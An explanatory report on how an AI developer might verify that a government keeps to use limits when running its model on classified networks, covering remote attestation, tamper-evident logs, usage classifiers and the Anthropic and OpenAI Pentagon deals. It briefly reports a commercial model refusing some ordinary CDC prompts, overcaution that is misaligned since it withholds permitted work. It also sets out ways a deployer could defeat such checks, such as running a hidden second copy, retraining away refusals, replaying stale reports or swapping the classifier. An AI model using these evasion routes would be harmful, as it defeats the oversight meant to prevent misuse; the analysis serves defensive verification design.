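# Hardware attestation, usage logs and usage counters for checking how governments use AI models on classified systems

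## What a developer can see once its model runs on a classified system

Hardware attestation, usage logs and usage counters are technical ways an AI developer might check how a government uses its model on a classified computer system. The developer, the company that trained the model, usually sells access under use limits, which are contract terms that forbid certain applications. In the United States, most disputes have been over limits on domestic mass surveillance and on weapons that kill without a human decision. When an ordinary business uses a model, the developer can typically monitor for forbidden requests. On a classified system, the government runs the machines, or has a contractor run them, and can deny the developer any access. This arrangement, called a customer-controlled deployment, leaves the developer with no evident way to check whether the government is following the use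 limits.

Several proposals would let the developer check the promise without seeing any secrets. Whether they could work depends on how these deployments run today, and the public record of that is mostly American. Much of it exists only because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got into a dispute with the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) and the two ended up in court.

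### How a model reaches a classified network

A large language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough of the right chips can run the model without further help from the company that trained it, so the model can work on a closed network.

Anthropic's case is the best documented. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. A contractor or cloud company then installs the model on its own platform. The cloud company and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare the results with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not perform or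 supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback and requests. The government approves the model for operational use only after this testing. The system around the model also needs accreditation, which is the government's formal decision that the system may operate with information of a given classification. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), the Pentagon grades its cloud systems by Impact Level, with Level 6 for information up to secret and Level 7 for highly restricted data.

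The term "classified network" covers systems that differ a good deal in how much information can leave them. The most closed is a government-owned machine behind an air gap, meaning it has no network connection to the outside world. An agency buys the servers, puts them in a guarded building and has its own staff run them. Software arrives on physical media that someone inspects at the door. Even a single number can leave only if an official agrees to release it and someone carries it out. The developer cannot connect remotely, and replacing an old model requires a new delivery.

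A commercial cloud company can also build a region for classified work, with data centers on their own network, separate from the public internet. Employees with security clearances run the machines, and agencies rent capacity. Amazon and Microsoft both sell this. From outside, the developer can see about as little as it can with the air-gapped machine. But the cloud company owns the hardware and is used to hosting other firms' software, so the developer's own programs and cleared staff could work inside the region if the customer agreed. Because the customer makes that decision, this is also a customer-controlled deployment.

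Devices in the field, which engineers call the edge, pose a different problem. The model runs on a chip inside a laptop at a forward post, a vehicle or a drone. The link home may be weak, jammed or deliberately turned off, and whoever holds the device can open the case. Drones of this kind are already in use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) cites a New York Times report from August on fully autonomous drones whose guidance software runs on Nvidia chips.

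### Claude Gov: a monitor that its maker cannot read

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. The Pentagon began using them in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic can observe almost none of that use, according to the account the court in California gave in August 2026.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Training shapes the model's behavior, separate safeguards look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy binds the customer by contract. On Claude Gov, the real-time layer is reduced to what the court called a "limited monitoring safeguard", a program that records risk scores for prompts. The program cannot block a request or affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores.

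Deployed models also do not change on their own, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut one down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the government tests before deciding whether to install it. Anthropic's only remaining control is its usage policy, which the court found to be "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

Much of this account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public sector business. Anthropic had a motive to deny having access, because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk and it needed to show that it couldn't sabotage anything. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had written in March that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behavior during a military operation. The government had every reason to document such a back door in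 court, but it produced no evidence of one and later backed away from the claim. Anthropic's statement that it can't see into the system is therefore fairly good evidence.

In a parallel case, Anthropic also told an appeals court, in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" and no access to any monitoring that runs alongside the model. The brief does leave room for cleared Anthropic engineers to work with a deployed model, but only if the Pentagon lets them in, for the Pentagon's purposes and under its oversight. An engineer working under those terms might well notice something about how the model is used.

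Part of what a developer would want already exists, because the monitor running beside Claude Gov is something like a usage classifier, a program that reads prompts and scores how likely they are to break a limit. It is unclear from the court's description whether anyone on the government side reads the scores, and if so, who. The developer has no way to receive a score, or even a monthly count of high scores. It would also need some reason to believe the numbers, such as evidence that the monitor was on the whole time and that nobody edited the record afterwards.

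Anthropic has to build in any safeguards before it delivers the model. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, so they work on an air-gapped machine as well as anywhere else. But they are imprecise. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial model might refuse, because intelligence analysts need a model that will work with secret documents. The commercial model's refusals caused problems even in civilian work. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to resolve the issue with its partners and the government. A prompt and a few attached files are also often not enough for a model to distinguish the study of a foreign network from mass domestic surveillance.

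### OpenAI's cloud-only deployment

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, describes a quite different arrangement. The models run only in the cloud, never on edge devices. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the software that screens a model's inputs and outputs, and keeps full discretion over it. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI wrote that this design "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, including by running and updating classifiers.

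Taken at face value, this lets OpenAI see in real time whether use is approaching a limit, which Anthropic cannot do. The cloud-only rule also keeps the model out of weapons that must work without a connection, and it puts the classifiers where someone can maintain them.

In its announcement, OpenAI does not explain whether the classifiers read every prompt or a sample, whether they can stop a request or only flag it, who reads the flags, or what happens if the Pentagon objects to an update. The largest omission is who "us" includes. A cleared researcher inside a classified region may see a flagged prompt, but must follow the same secrecy rules as everyone else on the network and presumably could not share the details with most of OpenAI's managers. If no verdict may leave the region, a few cleared people can verify compliance, but the company as a whole knows almost as little as Anthropic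 does.

The contract may settle some of this, but the public cannot read the relevant part. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. OpenAI's amendment of February 27 contains a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The papers released for Google and Elon Musk's xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may still contain one. The OpenAI amendment also provides for company engineers inside military commands to help government staff install and use the system, but the published wording does not give them an auditing role.

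Outsiders have also doubted the arrangement. On March 2 OpenAI announced that the agreement did not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) asked what would prevent such an agency from having another part of the department run tasks for it, and who would enforce the exclusion. A classifier that reads only text would help little, because the prompt looks the same whoever ordered the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly called the safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff. His remark carries limited weight because he was describing a rival on the day it won the business that Anthropic had lost, but OpenAI has not published the details that would refute it.

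A model's refusals are the one safeguard that works without giving the developer access to the classified system, and the Pentagon has asked for fewer of them. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document that the Pentagon released contained a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the clause came from an early draft, that the company rejected it and that the final agreement omits it.

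OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation is to terminate the contract. That is an ordinary remedy, and it presupposes that OpenAI finds out.

### Asking a contractor, and not knowing

Two public episodes involving Anthropic show how a developer learns about the use of its model when it cannot monitor that use itself. In one, before March 2026, an Anthropic executive commented on a military operation to a contractor that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Michael thought the comment questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in the operation. The court could not tell from the record whether the concern was about Claude's competence, the morality or legality of the use, or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Michael nonetheless listed the episode in his memorandum among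 the reasons for treating Anthropic as an unacceptable risk.

So the developer inquired through a middleman, and the customer took the conversation as a hostile act. This is a reason to prefer routine, automatic checks that both parties agree on beforehand. A question in the middle of an operation can sound like an accusation in a way that a scheduled report does not, even if the person asking only wanted to know whether the software was up to the job.

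In the other, graver case, an American strike hit a school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026, and killed about 120 children. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg asked Amodei in June whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the school strike, he did not know.

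Four months after the strike, which was among the most closely examined of the war, Anthropic could not establish whether its model had been involved, so it could not begin to assess whether the use was within its terms. This does not show that the Pentagon broke a use limit. The terms barred lethal autonomous warfare, which differs from helping a human officer sort through possible targets.

### Who supplies the classified networks now

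Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer on the US government's classified networks. It is now being removed from them under a supply-chain designation, which one federal court struck down in August 2026 and another upheld in September under a separate statute (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier, and Maven's users now have versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

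The replacements come from a list of eight companies that the War Department named in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, as Senator Warren's office noted in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The letter dates the announcement to May 1 and says the deployments will be at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Some of the eight companies train models, some own data centers, some make chips, and some do more than one of these. Under any scheme that relies on hardware, the developer that set a limit may therefore need the cooperation of a chipmaker and a cloud company that never agreed to police it.

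Outsiders know most about the deployment that the Pentagon is shutting down. For OpenAI, the public record on monitoring consists of a claim and a redacted section, and it contains even less for the other suppliers. Some of those suppliers may have few limits to check, given the Pentagon's policy that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

### The cryptographic tools, and what people propose to build with them

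The proposals for closing the gap draw on a few standard tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The common function SHA-256 turns an input of practically any size, from a one-line prompt to a terabyte of weights, into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit of it gives a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore record the hash of the weights it delivered and compare it later with the hash of the weights on the machine. But a hash hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. Someone who suspects that a prompt was one of a thousand sentences can hash all thousand and look for a match, so even a list of hashes may be too revealing to leave a classified network.

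Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. A developer can ship its model's weights encrypted and withhold the key until it is satisfied about where they will run. But chips need unencrypted weights to compute at a useful speed, so while the model runs, its unencrypted weights are in the memory of a machine that somebody else owns.

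A sender can get a secret to a recipient safely by using a mathematically linked pair of keys, one public and one private. The recipient publishes the public key and keeps the private one secret, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. If a chip holds a private key that never leaves it, a developer can send that chip the key that decrypts the model's weights and know that no other device can read the message. The developer must first be sure that the public key belongs to the chip. Manufacturers vouch for this with certificates, which are signed statements that tie a key to a device.

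A digital signature uses a private key and its matching public key to show where data came from. The signer hashes the data and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature shows that the data were signed with the private key and have not changed since, but not that they are true. If a computer in a classified region signs a statement that it processed no forbidden prompts last month, the developer can tell which key signed it. Whether the developer should believe the statement depends on the software that counted the prompts and on whether anyone has copied the key.

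With remote attestation, a chip would sign a statement of which software and model it started, so that the developer could check remotely that the agreed versions were running. Confidential computing would run the model inside an enclave, a part of the processor whose memory the machine's other software cannot read or alter. A tamper-evident log would record use so that later changes or deletions could be detected. A usage report would send a verdict or a count out of the classified system, but not the prompts. A licensed-use counter would let the model run for a set amount or period of use and then require a renewal from the developer.

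## What would have to be proved to show that use stayed within the limits

Suppose an intelligence office runs a model on a closed network for a month and then tells the developer that it kept to the use limits. To accept this on evidence, and not just on the office's word, the developer would have to establish five things:

- Identity: the model and safeguards that ran were the agreed ones.
- Completeness: the evidence covers every use, including uses of any other copy of the model.
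- Classification: whoever or whatever judged each use to be permitted was right. (In this sense the word has nothing to do with secrecy.)
- Authenticity: the evidence is genuine and current.
- Confidentiality: the evidence revealed nothing secret.

Compliance is verified only if all five hold, and any of them can fail while others hold. An office could run the agreed model with its classifier switched on and keep an honest record of every prompt, but also run a second copy of the weights on another server. Identity would hold on the machine that the developer checks, but the evidence would be incomplete. Another office could retrain the model slightly so that it stops refusing, then use it only for permitted work. It would break no use limit, but the agreed safeguards would be gone. A complete and genuine record might contain 50,000 requests, each to summarize a different person's public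 posts. A classifier reading them one at a time could score each as harmless, even though together they could amount to mass surveillance. An office could also resend a clean report from March in June, which would prove nothing about its use in June. Even if the hourly prompt counts were accurate, an outsider could learn from them that a headquarters was busy all night before a strike.

Confidentiality is easy to achieve alone, because the customer can let nothing out, as happens with Claude Gov.

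Proof that the agreed model ran is only as informative as the agreement's description of that model. The disputed OpenAI contract document asked for "minimal refusal rates" in its definition of "OpenAI Mission Models", which OpenAI was to test and refine. Biddle reported that the later contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but that the government redacted all of its text. A chip could therefore prove that the agreed model ran, and the public would still not know whether that model was cautious.

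Much of the research on this kind of proof concerns treaties between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the problem in a similar way. Inspectors must check that a state's declared uses took place as declared, that those uses follow the rules, that known data centers did nothing else, and that no hidden data centers exist. A state that wants to cheat will do it wherever inspectors are least likely to notice, so the whole scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check. For example, if a developer would catch a swapped model 99 percent of the time but a second copy only 5 percent of the time, a government that cheats carefully will use a second copy, and the developer will have about a 5 percent chance of catching it.

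Completeness is probably the weakest check for a use limit. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that occupy thousands of chips for months, whereas a few servers can run a copy of a large model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue receipts for their work, which an operator could add up to show what its chips had not done. But the sum covers only listed chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests closely monitoring every chip in a data center and preventing the model's weights from leaving it.

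Even a perfect record of what was computed does not show whether each use was permitted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips. This method provides raw evidence, which others would have to use to judge compliance.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty mechanisms for governing a model in use into three groups. Monitoring produces evidence of what the system is doing. Verification gives someone grounds to trust that evidence. Enforcement limits what the system does.

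By these definitions, the program that scores prompts alongside Claude Gov monitors use but does not verify compliance. A refusal that the model learned in training is enforcement, but it gives the developer no evidence that it worked. OpenAI's classifiers, by themselves, also only monitor. To verify compliance, OpenAI would need good reason to believe that every prompt passed through the classifiers and that nobody changed the results. It may have good reason, since it runs the software.

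Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as "currently deployable", which means only that a major commercial provider already uses the underlying technology in its products. The fifteen include counting the text a model processes, filtering its outputs, licensing each deployment and switching a deployment off. Ansari rates attestation from inside an enclave as "near-term", or two to three years away. Cloud companies already rent out enclaves, but none of the four providers in the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offers attested answers through its ordinary model service. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology.

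Two mechanisms are more ambitious and still need research, which on Ansari's scale means five to ten years. One is a certificate that ties each output to the prompt, the weights and the enclave. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the weights or the prompt, that a particular model produced an output. Such a proof would suit a classified system very well, but for the largest models it requires orders of magnitude more computing than is practical.

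These ratings assume that whoever runs the model cooperates. Ansari also rates each mechanism against a deployer with the resources of a state, and finds none adequate and seventeen inadequate. Most of them work on a platform that the provider controls, and a state can run the model on its own machines. The three that keep some value are enclave attestation, rate limits, and signatures that a provider's servers attach to the model's reasoning and its calls to other software. But on an air-gapped government machine, the provider has no servers to sign anything and no platform for enforcing rate limits. Only attestation remains, and Ansari rates it as partial because a state might compromise the chipmaker's keys.

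The ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on the readiness of five and was one step more cautious about the other two. Some of the scores against adversaries are odd. For example, enclave attestation scores better against a deployer of medium capability than against a weak one. The conclusion about states doesn't depend on these details because it follows from who owns the machines.

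Attestation has one clear advantage over the other mechanisms. If someone retrained a model to remove its refusals, attestation that had not been falsified would show that the weights had changed.

### What decides whether a use is permitted

The two limits at the center of the American disputes show how much of the judgment depends on facts that no computer holds.

| | Mass domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
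|---|---|---|
| A chip could show | Which model and safeguards ran, and how much work they did | The same, and whether the chip is a data-center type or one for small devices |
| A log could show | How many requests came in, how fast and from which accounts | When the model proposed a target and when an account approved it, if the approval software writes to the log |
| A classifier could show | Whether a prompt seems to ask for a profile of a person or group | Whether a prompt seems to ask for help in choosing or attacking targets |
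| Facts outside the machine | Whether the people are Americans, how the agency got the data, what it intended | Whether a person really reviewed the strike, whether the law required it, what the weapon did next |

Anthropic's worry about surveillance is largely about aggregation. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. This kind of harm is hard to see in a single prompt. In *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026), an unnamed source familiar with the negotiations said that a classifier could not tell whether a request to summarize an American's social media posts was a one-off or part of a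 mass program.

That is true of a classifier that reads one prompt at a time. A log of all requests would show whether the office asked for one summary or 50,000, unless the office spread the requests over many accounts and systems. The log often would not show whether the people were Americans, because names and phone identifiers seldom establish that. The office could also ask the model to write a search program and then run the program without the model, which would leave only one coding request in the log.

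OpenAI's version of the limit also depends on intent, because its contract bars using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. A former Pentagon official called that caveat "the get out of jail free card" in an interview with The Intercept (2026). Laperruque shows why the word matters with the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of them were Americans, the military was collecting sensitive information on nearly a million people, arguably without tracking any of them intentionally.

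The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. OpenAI's contract mentions the "use" of purchased data, which may or may not exclude that reading. The developer and the Pentagon could therefore look at the same complete, genuine log and disagree about whether it contains a violation.

Whether the use of a model in weapons stayed within the limits usually depends on what a person did. Anthropic's limit covers weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely". A log might record that an account approved a target eleven seconds after the model proposed it, but not whether the officer looked at anything. The timing is still useful evidence. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose staff spent less than a minute on each target it generated and described themselves as a "stamp of approval". Accurate timestamps would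 have shown how short those reviews were. But if the officer approves the target in another program or over a radio, the model's log will not record the approval. Field's source likewise said that classifiers could not confirm that a human had reviewed a target before the strike.

OpenAI's limit on weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so a verifier would also need to know what the rules required in each case. The company's decision to deploy only in the cloud is much easier to check because it concerns where the weights are, but it corresponds less closely to what people fear. Field's source argued that much of the computing that leads up to a strike happens in the cloud, even if the final decision happens on a local machine.

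Rules that a machine can check tend to be blunt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares a ban on all prompts about cybersecurity with a ban on offensive cyber operations. The broad ban is easier to enforce, but it would also stop people from using AI to defend their own networks.

### Three kinds of customer

How much of this evidence a developer needs depends on what kind of violation it is worried about. A customer that wants to comply can still break the limits by mistake, for example when an analyst misreads a rule or a contractor leaves a filter off after an update. This customer will share honest evidence, so an ordinary log and a classifier may be enough, and the customer can run both itself and report the results. The classifier can be useful even if it misses most violations, because it has many chances to catch a repeated mistake. Ansari's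 fifteen ready mechanisms are most useful for this kind of customer.

A covert violator will break a limit only if it expects to get away with it, and it will look for the weakest check. Complete and authentic records therefore matter far more than they would with an honest customer. The developer needs a log that the customer could not have altered, made by software that the customer could not have replaced. It doesn't need to be certain of catching a violation, since a moderate chance of detection deters people who stand to lose enough. But ending the contract, OpenAI's stated remedy, may not be much of a loss to a department with several other suppliers.

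The covert violator may also be a single office that is hiding a program from its own lawyers and inspectors. Ansari's most pessimistic ratings apply to an adversary with a state's full resources, and such an office has far fewer. It probably can't obtain a chipmaker's signing keys, and any engineer who helps it run a second copy of the model might talk. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and staff interviews among their verification methods, and note that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A technical check that a skilled team could defeat may still deter such an office, because defeating it would mean telling more people about the program.

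A customer that openly refuses checks has no need to hide anything. The Pentagon took a position close to this with Anthropic, although it was rejecting the limits themselves, which would leave nothing to verify. It insisted on "any lawful use" and, according to Amodei, threatened to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) summarized the Pentagon's view: the department should handle national security under the law, without a private company dictating to it.

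Technical evidence cannot bind a customer like this, because it only informs someone who may then act. If the customer won't let a chip answer a request for attestation, the developer learns only that it refused. However, Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a state that won't cooperate is in violation. A developer could ask for a similar contract term, under which a missing report counts as a breach. To enforce the term, the developer would need a court to uphold it, or be willing to stop supplying new models, and neither would by itself remove the weights from a government machine. A model that stops working without a renewed key would give the developer more leverage, but the customer would have to accept that condition before delivery and could buy from another supplier instead.

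## Remote attestation: proving which model and safeguards were running

Remote attestation, a chip's signed statement of which software it started, mainly addresses identity, the first of the developer's five requirements. Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider already use it to check what those computers are running. A developer would use it to check a computer that its customer controls.

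### From the chip's key to the verdict

The usual terms come from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. In these terms, the machine under examination is the attester. A verifier checks the attester's evidence, and a relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion. In a customer-controlled deployment, the government's server would be the attester and the developer would be the relying party. The developer could also be the verifier, or both sides could agree on a third party.

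*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how remote attestation works on AMD's server processors. AMD burns secret values into each chip during manufacture. A small, separate processor on the same chip combines these values with the version numbers of the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, to derive a signing key. AMD certifies the matching public key through a chain of signatures back to its root key. Anyone with a trusted copy of the root public key can therefore tell that a signature came from a particular AMD chip with particular firmware.

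The next step is a measured start-up. The enclave here is a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the chip encrypts. As the server loads the enclave's first contents, block by block, the small processor updates a running hash:

new hash = SHA-384(old hash, hash of the block, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each step includes the previous result, so loading the same blocks in a different order gives a different final value. The final value, called the launch measurement, typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up files, but nothing that loads from disk afterwards.

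A large model's weights load after the chip has measured the software, so that software must hash the weights itself and pass the result to the chip, which includes 64 bytes supplied by the enclave in every report it signs. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this, built with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. Its signed evidence includes hashes of the model, the query and the response. Producing this evidence added less than 11 percent to the running time of common operations on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Hashes of queries should not leave a classified system, because someone could guess a prompt and check the guess against its hash.

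To check that the evidence is current, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number. The enclave puts the nonce into its 64 bytes and requests a report. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the launch measurement, the 64 bytes, the firmware versions, some security settings and the signature. If the nonce in the report matches the one the verifier sent, the chip must have signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce.

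The verifier then follows the certificates back to AMD's root key, looks for them on AMD's list of revoked certificates, and checks the report's signature. A valid signature proves only that a genuine chip produced the report. Before reaching a verdict, the verifier must also compare the measurements with the expected ones, which Birkholz and colleagues call reference values, and confirm that debugging is switched off.

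### Passports and background checks

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier, much as an employer contacts an applicant's previous employers. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier first, gets a signed result and presents that to the relying party, as a traveller shows a passport at a border.

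Cohere, an AI company, uses both the background-check and passport models in a product that runs its AI models inside enclaves. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, on AMD chips the customer's program sends the nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks it before sending any prompts. This is a background check with the same computer as verifier and relying party, although Nvidia's online service checks the evidence from the accelerator. On Intel chips, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token, and the customer's program checks Intel's signature. This token serves as the passport and lasts only a few minutes.

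One advantage of a passport for a classified system is that a verifier inside the classified region could read the full evidence and send out only a signed verdict. Security officers may well prefer this, because raw evidence includes firmware versions, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can target a device more effectively if they know it runs weak firmware. But the developer would then have to trust a verifier on the customer's premises. The verifier could be a cleared employee of the developer, or a machine that attests to its own software, as Intel's service can. Either way, the passport would need to be valid for weeks, because a token like Cohere's would expire before a courier could deliver it.

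### Why the accelerator has to attest too

The verifier needs attestations from both the server's main processor, which starts the software, and the AI accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic. The processor's attestation alone would not show whether the accelerator was genuine or had its protections switched on. An attestation from only the accelerator would cover its firmware and driver, but not which model or classifier the processor had loaded. Nvidia's confidential GPUs also need an enclave on the host processor before they can attest, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

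The accelerator has its own fused key and a separate certificate chain, which has five links in the Nvidia design that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines. So the verifier receives two signed reports. An operator could still mislead the verifier with valid reports, by pairing one from an uncompromised processor with one from a GPU in another rack.

In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) prevent simple mixing by placing the GPU's report inside the data that the Intel processor signs. Chantasantitam and colleagues also have the two devices agree on secret session keys at start-up, so only the GPU that passed the check can read what the processor sends.

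### A classified server, step by step

Suppose an agency runs a model on an air-gapped server. The agreed weights have hash M, the usage classifier has hash C and the logging program has hash L. A small start-up program loads all three and passes every prompt and answer through the classifier and the logging program.

1. The developer and the agency each build the start-up program from the same source code and confirm that they get the same launch measurement. The agency gives the developer the certificates of the server's chips.
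2. The developer picks a nonce, N, and writes it to a disc. The agency's security staff inspect the disc and carry it in.
3. The start-up program copies the weights, the classifier and the logger into protected memory and hashes them there, so that nobody can swap a file between the check and its use. It also gives N to the GPU and collects a signed report, whose hash is G.
4. The program computes D = SHA-512(N, M, C, L, G). SHA-512 is a longer relative of SHA-256, and its output is exactly 64 bytes, so D fits the space in the report.
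5. The processor signs a report that contains the launch measurement and D.
6. An official reviews the two reports and approves their release, and a courier takes them out on approved media.
7. The developer checks both signatures and certificate chains, compares the launch measurement and the GPU's measurements with the expected ones, and recomputes D from its own copies of N, M, C and L and the GPU's report.

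If the agency replaced the classifier with one that flags nothing, the start-up program would compute a different D and the comparison would fail. The agency could alter the start-up program to hash the old classifier while using the new one, but then the launch measurement would not match the expected value.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a wrapper of this sort around AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They altered a line of the safety filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed evidence in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100, and verification caught every change. Producing the signed evidence took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five thousandths of a second. The computation therefore takes a trivial share of the total time on an air-gapped system, where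 people have to approve and carry the data.

### Checking offline, and what a delay of weeks costs

In this example, the developer checks the evidence on an ordinary internet-connected computer and can download the latest certificates and revocation lists. A verifier inside the classified region can't download anything, so it needs stored copies of the chipmakers' root and intermediate certificates, a certificate for each chip, revocation lists, and the expected measurements for the GPU's firmware and driver. On AMD's processors, the chip's certificate changes with every firmware update. Verifiers normally fetch the GPU's expected measurements and revocation status from Nvidia's online services, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, so someone would have to carry copies into the region.

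Those copies go out of date. If a chip's signing key leaked the day after a delivery, the verifier inside would keep accepting that chip until the next delivery. The verifier could refuse to use a list older than, say, thirty days, but then a late delivery would stop all verification.

Proving that evidence is fresh is harder. Birkholz and colleagues discuss clocks, nonces and epoch identifiers, which are values a distributor sends out periodically to mark the current period. Many enclaves have no trustworthy clock of their own and would rely on one that the agency sets. Anyone who can delay the epoch identifiers can make old evidence look current, and on a closed network the agency can delay them. The nonce is the best of the three because the developer chooses it.

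But a nonce shows only the earliest time the chip could have signed. If the disc takes a week to get in and the reports take two weeks to get out, the developer knows only that the agreed software was in place at some moment during those 21 days. The agency could have started the approved system, answered the challenge in ten minutes and run something else for the rest of the time. Patidar and colleagues, whose machines are online, require an answer to a new nonce about every 72 minutes, or 420 checks over the same three weeks. Putting 420 nonces on one disc would not help, because the agency could answer them all in the same ten minutes.

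The enclave could narrow this gap by creating a signing key at start-up that exists only in its memory, and including the public half in the data behind D. A restart would destroy the key, so signing next month's answer with the same key would show that the enclave had not restarted in between. Asad and colleagues describe using the same kind of binding to secure network connections. Whoever runs the server could still pause the enclave for days and use the hardware for something else, but an accurate log would then show implausibly little use.

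Delay also hurts an agency that means well. If a contractor installed the wrong classifier by mistake, nobody outside would notice for weeks, but a verifier inside could catch the error the same day. Frequent checks inside therefore work best alongside occasional reports to the developer.

### Linking a hash to a tested model

A matching M shows that the weights are the agreed ones, but somebody must also know how the model behaves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to link a model's weights to its test results. In this design, a model's owner and an auditor do not trust each other, so the owner sends the model to an enclave in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When someone later uses the model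 in another enclave, signed evidence links the answer they receive to the audited model.

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which at the time meant using ordinary processors instead of GPUs. To fit the available memory, the researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering summarization, general knowledge and toxic conversation, and compared it with the 16-bit model on a GPU:

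| | 4-bit model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

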